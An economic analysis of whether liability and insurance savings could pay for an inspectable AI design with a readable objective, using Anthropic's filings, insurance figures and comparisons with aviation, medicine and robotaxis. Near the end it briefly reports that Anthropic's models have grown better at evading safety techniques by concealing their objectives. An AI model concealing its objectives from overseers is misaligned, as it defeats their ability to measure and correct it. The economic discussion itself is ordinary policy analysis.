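No frontier developer is known to publish what it pays for liability insurance. Anthropic's prospectus does report a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, equal to about a third of the company's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Sellers notes that insurance did not fully cover the settlement. If an inspectable design had saved a fifth of that amount, it would have justified a performance penalty costing more than 6% of that year's revenue.

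A readable objective inside Claude would probably have saved Anthropic nothing, though. The writers who sued objected that the company had downloaded pirated copies of their books, and a readable objective would not have stopped employees from doing that. Even a developer with enormous liability costs gains nothing from inspectability if the claims are unrelated to what its model was pursuing. Part of its insurance bill may be unrelated too. Sellers reports that Anthropic's costs for directors' and officers' insurance are rising, but that insurance protects executives against lawsuits over how they run the company, and only some of those suits would follow an accident caused by a model.

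Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement has also become smaller relative to its revenue. Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, and the settlement would be 4.5% of that. Unless claims grow as fast as revenue, the performance penalty that a developer can bear will shrink.

A 5% penalty would have cost Anthropic $1.7 billion over those nine months, more than the whole settlement. Saving a fifth of its liability and insurance costs would have covered that only if those costs had reached $8.3 billion, equal to 44% of what it spent on computing and infrastructure. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic's adjusted profit margin for the first half of the year, which leaves out share-based pay and some donations, was about 10%, so a 5% penalty could have taken half of that profit.

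The best public figure for OpenAI is its insurance limit, which CSIS puts at roughly $300 million. Even if the premium were 10% of that limit, OpenAI would pay $30 million a year, which is at most 0.3% of its revenue of well above $10 billion. Saving a fifth of the premium would cover a penalty of no more than 0.06% of revenue. Including the damages that OpenAI expects to pay beyond its insurance would raise this figure, but those damages are not public and may depend heavily on the lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in.

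### Liability costs in aviation, medicine and taxis

Older industries show how high these costs can go. American makers of small aircraft had sales of close to $1.25 billion in both 1976 and 1986, including business jets, while their liability costs rose from $24 million to $210 million. The US government's Medicare Economic Index tracks the cost of running a doctor's practice, including the doctor's own earnings. Malpractice insurance made up 4.3% of that cost in the version based on 2006 data and 1.4% in the version based on 2017 data.

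A rough estimate for driverless taxis can use the second Waymo study, which counted nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles. The estimate assumes that each property claim costs $7,000, each injury claim costs $30,000, and the company earns $2 per mile. The table applies the same assumptions to the claims expected from human drivers.

| Business | Liability or insurance costs as a share of revenue | Largest bearable penalty if a design saved a fifth |
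|---|---|---|
| Small-aircraft makers, 1976 | 2% | 0.4% |
| Small-aircraft makers, 1986 | 17% | 3.4% |
| Doctors' practices, 2006 data | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Doctors' practices, 2017 data | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Waymo's robotaxis, assumed claim costs | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Human-driven taxis, same assumptions | 2.6% | 0.5% |

None of these businesses could have covered a 5% performance penalty with the savings. The aircraft makers of 1986 came closest, but by then Cessna was stopping production of its small piston aircraft. If liability costs are so high that reducing them would pay for a much worse-performing design, they may also be high enough to make a company leave the market.

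Costs vary widely around these averages. Obstetricians and surgeons pay far more for malpractice insurance than most other doctors, so an AI system for the operating theatre could justify a larger performance penalty than one for a general practice. The robotaxi estimate is especially sensitive to large claims, because a single $10 million verdict would raise costs over the same distance from 0.2% of revenue to about 20%. But if Waymo's claims stay as rare and as cheap as the table assumes, an inspectable design could save almost nothing.

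### What shrinks the saving

A company that can pay for its own accidents doesn't need to persuade an insurer that it understands its model. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Sacra, although it had to pay $69.8 billion under purchase and lease agreements within a year. A self-insured developer still saves money by preventing accidents, but it gets no discount for reducing an insurer's uncertainty. In the earlier example, that discount was the whole $80,000 difference between the two hotel agents' premiums.

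Captives have a similar effect, since no outside insurer sets the price. Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*, describes their spread among owners of AI data centres. Those captives cover physical damage, but developers that become familiar with them might later use them for liability too.

Contracts can move losses to the customer. Suppose the developer of the hotel agent has liability costs of 5% of revenue, then adds a clause that shifts 60% of them to hotels. Its own costs fall to 2% of revenue, and the largest performance penalty its savings could cover falls from 1% to 0.4%. The hotels now bear costs equal to 3% of the developer's revenue, and an inspectable agent would save them a fifth of that. If they recognised this, they would pay 0.6% more for the inspectable agent, and the developer could again cover a penalty of 1%. But a hotel that can't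 tell the designs apart, or doesn't expect an accident, won't pay extra.

A clause of this kind doesn't bind the burned guest, who never signed the contract, and it may not be enforceable even against the hotel. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic told investors its contractual caps on liability may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over what agents do. Anthropic also considers it unsettled whether an agent's action can legally bind the customer who deployed it. In September, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, suggested that developers or the users who instruct agents would be liable, but questioned whether an innocent user should be liable for an unforeseen result. If courts excuse those users, developers will bear more of the cost and keep more of the saving from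 a safer design. The uncapped indemnities in Anthropic's prospectus have the same effect, because they require the developer to cover customers' losses.

A performance penalty costs a developer more when its competitors are hard to hold liable. Sacra describes how Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI release models that customers can adapt and run through other providers. A plaintiff in an American court might struggle to collect damages from Moonshot, but could still sue an American company that built a product on Moonshot's model. If liability costs an American developer 5% of revenue, a rival that avoids this cost can charge about 5% less. Customers tempted by the lower price will be quicker to leave if the American model also performs worse.

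Developers may also expect the government to rescue them after a disaster. Trout lists this "charity hazard" among the reasons companies take too little care. A developer that expects the government to pay half of its largest losses will count only half of those losses in C.

### What enlarges the saving

Losing insurance can give a developer more reason to prevent accidents. If its insurer bases premiums on revenue, an inspectable design saves the developer almost nothing while it is insured. Suppose the insurer withdraws coverage and the developer expects to pay damages equal to 2% of revenue. If an inspectable design prevented a fifth of those damages, the savings would cover a performance penalty costing up to 0.4% of revenue.

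Anthropic has warned that its present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It has also warned that the insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). A readable objective could help with expertise by making the model easier for underwriters to understand, but it would not give insurers more capital.

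Punitive damages would also raise C, particularly in states that don't let insurers pay them. A written list of trade-offs between safety and price could help avoid these damages, but it could also attract them.

Customers who buy only from insured suppliers could matter much more than any of these. Trout and colleagues argue that smaller AI companies need insurance to win contracts with large businesses, and must adopt the safeguards their insurers require to get it. An inspectable design could then protect sales as well as reduce costs. The extra benefit, as a share of revenue, is

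share of sales that require insurance × increase in the chance of getting it

Suppose a fifth of the hotel agent's sales depend on insurance, and an inspectable design raises the chance of getting it from 70% to 95%. The developer would gain 5% of revenue on average, enough to cover a 5% penalty without any saving on claims.

This result depends almost entirely on the 25-point increase, and there is no evidence yet that inspectability produces one. An opaque system with good filters can often satisfy the insurers that sell AI policies. If the increase were only two points, the benefit would fall to 0.4% of revenue.

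Large developers can also reassure customers without buying insurance. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to cover customers' copyright losses from its Copilot tools, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others had made similar promises, as Trout and colleagues recount. Customers may consider a promise from a company with more than $100 billion in cash and investments as good as an insurance policy. Customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September, according to Sacra, and Dina reports that many of its largest customers have no long-term contract. This gives large customers bargaining power, but they can use it to demand an indemnity, which doesn't require Anthropic to change its model's design.

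### Where an inspectable design could pay

The best candidates for inspectable designs are small companies whose agents do narrow, risky work for hospitals, banks or hotel chains. Their liability costs are high relative to their revenue, their customers are likely to ask for insurance, and a written objective may reduce performance only slightly when the task is as well defined as negotiating a supply contract. If liability costs are 5% of revenue, a company that saves a fifth of them and gets the cautious two-point improvement in access to insurance could bear a performance penalty of 1.4%. If it saves only a twentieth and its access to insurance doesn't improve, it could bear 0.25%.

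For writing assistants and most office software, the savings would cover only a small performance penalty, even under generous assumptions. If liability costs are 0.5% of revenue and an inspectable design eliminated half of them, the savings would cover a penalty of only 0.25% of revenue. The developer might still choose an inspectable design because it is easier to debug or sell, but liability and insurance costs would have little effect on that decision.

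Frontier models are the hardest case because their largest possible losses have never happened. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If so, a readable objective might be able to prevent a larger share of disasters, provided the objective really governs the model.

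Suppose Anthropic has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that ruins it, and an inspectable design would prevent a fifth of that risk. Its revenue is about $44 billion a year at the average pace of the first nine months of 2026. If it counted as its potential loss only the $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit it could pay out, the savings could cover a performance penalty of 0.07% of revenue. If it counted its whole value, which Sacra puts at $1.5 trillion, they could cover 0.7%. With the same value and a 1% yearly chance of disaster, they could cover almost 7%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance. Most of the loss in the last two calculations would fall on shareholders through the collapse of the business, whether or not a court awarded damages.
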